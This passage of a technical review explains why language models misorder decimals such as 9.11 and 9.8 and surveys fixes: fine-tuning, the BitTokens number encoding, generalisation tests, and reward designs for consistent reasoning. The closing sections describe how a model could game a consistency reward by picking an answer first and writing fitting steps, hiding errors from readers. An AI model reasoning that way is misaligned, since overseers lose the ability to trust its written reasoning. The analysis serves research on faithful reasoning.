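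Fine-tuning also seemed to help a lot with picking the larger decimal. By the paper's measure, the original Llama had not learned this task well at any length, while the fine-tuned version had learned it for numbers of up to 75 digits, compared with 10 for GPT-4o. But this measure is based on how many digits of the answer are correct, so a model can lose points by choosing the wrong number or by failing to copy the right one in full. GPT-4o's answers to long questions often had the wrong length, and the original Llama may also have lost points for the format of its answers. The larger Llama-3.1-70B had not learned the task well at any length either, and it did far worse than the older Llama-2-7B at comparing whole numbers of equal length.

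These results cover only the models' answers, because the models wrote no reasoning. Yuchi and colleagues likewise improved comparisons by fine-tuning, with or without a probe loss, but did not test for contradictions.

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out each step of a given program before answering. Given two numbers in scientific notation with 38 to 40 digits, it then picked the larger every time, compared with 97% to 98% of the time for the version trained to answer directly. The step-by-step version was also about 17 times slower, which is a large slowdown for a gain of two or three percentage points on a comparison the model can already do well.

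### Giving each number a single token

Kreitner and colleagues replaced the digits with one token that carries the number's value. Their method, BitTokens, was released in October 2025 and uses the 64-bit format in which computers usually store decimals. It writes a number v as

v = (−1)^s × (1 + m) × 2^(E − 1023)

where s is one bit for the sign, E takes 11 bits and sets the scale, and m is a fraction stored in 52 bits. For the numbers in the famous question, this gives

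9.8 = 1.225 × 2³

9.11 = 1.13875 × 2³

The sign and scale are the same, so the comparison depends on m, which is 0.225 for 9.8 and 0.13875 for 9.11. In binary, these begin 0.0011 and 0.0010. They first differ at the fourth bit after the point, where 9.8 has the 1, so 9.8 is larger.

The method represents each bit of a number as 1 or −1 in the list of values that the model receives. It also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, which help with division. When the model writes a number, a separate output layer predicts its bits and software converts them into digits.

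This encoding makes 9.8 and 9.80 the same input, so the number of digits after the point can no longer mislead the model. It might also prevent some contradictions, since a model that correctly judges 9.80 to be greater than 9.11 would receive the same two numbers when it compares 9.8 with 9.11. Nobody has tested this, and the surrounding text could still change the answer.

The researchers trained models of 117 million parameters on six number tasks and ordinary text. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

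| Task | Up to three digits per token | One digit per token | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Sorting | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 98.2% |

The gains are large for multiplication and division but small for comparison, where there was little room for improvement. When the researchers trained models only to find the largest or smallest number, the model with one token per digit scored 100.0% and the BitTokens model scored 99.9%. Models can therefore learn the comparison despite uneven tokens, given enough suitable examples.

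Putting a value in a single token is not enough. An older method, xVal, multiplies a single learned list of numbers by the value. It scored 0.1% on the largest-or-smallest task because it could not represent numbers precisely enough. BitTokens did much worse than ordinary digits at calculating the mean of a list. The researchers explain that a model writing digits can refine its answer over several tokens, while one using BitTokens must produce it all at once.

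The method would also give the same encoding to versions 9.1 and 9.10, which are different versions but equal as decimals. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial model would need a reliable way to decide which strings are numbers and how to format them. They have not tried BitTokens in a large model.

### Does a fix carry over to other numbers?

A developer could remove the error by adding the comparison of 9.11 and 9.8 to the training data with the right answer. The model might learn how decimals work, but it might also memorize the pair or learn to choose the shorter number. Fixing one pair may not fix others. Sandoval's repair of Llama's attention worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

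Negative numbers are a good test, because −9.11 is larger than −9.8 and a model that has only learned to prefer 9.8 will get this wrong. The tester should also hold back some lengths and formats from training and put the numbers in a short story about prices or weights. To check for overcorrection, the tester should ask which *version* is later. In Liang's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shifted so far towards reading numbers as decimals that it misordered versions 9.9 and 9.11.

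The evidence suggests that improvements are often limited to problems similar to the training examples. The 2026 survey concludes that fine-tuning on comparison and conversion works better within the formats used in training than across formats. In its own tests on *Number Cookbook* tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6% on familiar lengths to 40.2% on longer numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. However, outsiders don't know what lengths these models saw in training, and longer problems are harder anyway.

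The survey also argues that skill with bare numbers doesn't carry over reliably to word problems. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 scored 92.5% on familiar *Number Cookbook* questions but 26.4% on a set of school word problems. The second score is suspiciously low for such easy problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on a version with an added clause (85.5%) than on the main version (75.7%), so the answer format or grading may have affected the results.

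### Rewarding consistent reasoning

None of these training methods directly penalizes a contradiction. Developers can do that by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. Process reward models grade each step, and according to the 2026 survey, research from 2022 and 2023 showed that this makes arithmetic more reliable than grading only the result. An accurate grader will penalize both a false claim about decimals and a step that conflicts with an earlier one. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, however, such graders missed many contradictory steps.

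A simpler reward checks only whether the steps support the final answer. Let A be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let C be 1 if the steps support it and 0 if they don't. A developer might choose

R = A + 0.1C

so that being right counts ten times as much as being consistent. This looks safe, but it can backfire with a common training method called GRPO, which *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* also uses. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and scores each by

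(R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose all eight replies in a group answer 9.11. Four correctly calculate that 9.80 > 9.11 and so contradict their answer, while the other four consistently argue that 11 is more than 8. The contradictory replies get a reward of 0 and the consistent ones get 0.1, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.05. After normalization, the contradictory replies score −1 and the consistent ones +1. Because the small bonus is the only difference in reward between the replies, training pushes the model away from the correct calculation.

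Multiplying the two parts avoids this:

R = A × C

Now all eight replies get 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Once some replies are both right and consistent, only those get a reward, and training discourages both wrong answers and contradictions. These are predictions from the formulas. An experiment would have to measure accuracy and contradictions separately, because either could improve while the other got worse.

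#### Shorter reasoning

Training a model to write less might also reduce contradictions, since a shorter chain of thought contains fewer statements that can conflict. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* sets a separate length limit for each training question. The limit gets shorter if at least 80% of the model's previous attempts were correct, and otherwise returns to the maximum of about 16,000 tokens.

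On five mathematics benchmarks, this training cut the average reply of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 10,280 tokens to 3,537 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2%. To compare 8.11 with 8.9, the trained model no longer rewrote 0.9 as 0.90. It compared the tenths digits, 1 and 9, directly. The training also rewarded right answers, so that reward, rather than the shorter replies, may have raised accuracy. Another method, TokenSkip, cut the average reply to 1,697 tokens but lowered accuracy to 30.9%. Neither result includes a count of contradictions.

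### Could consistent reasoning still be unfaithful?

A model can satisfy a reward for consistency either by letting its steps determine the answer or by choosing the answer first and writing steps that fit. The text may be identical in both cases, so a reward based on the text would be the same. A model that picks 9.8 because of its position in the question could receive the full reward by adding a correct comparison of the tenths.

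The second route is especially easy for a question like 9.11 versus 9.8, which a model can answer without writing any steps. An experimenter could test which route training encourages by editing the model's written steps, both before and after training, and checking whether the answer changes with them. Swapping the order of the numbers would also show whether the answer depends on their position.

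Training for consistency could make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose that 40 of a model's 1,000 replies are wrong and 30 of those contradict themselves. A careful reader who knows nothing about decimals can catch those 30 but will miss the other 10. If training cuts the wrong replies to 30 and only 3 of those contradict themselves, the model makes fewer errors, but the same reader now misses 27.
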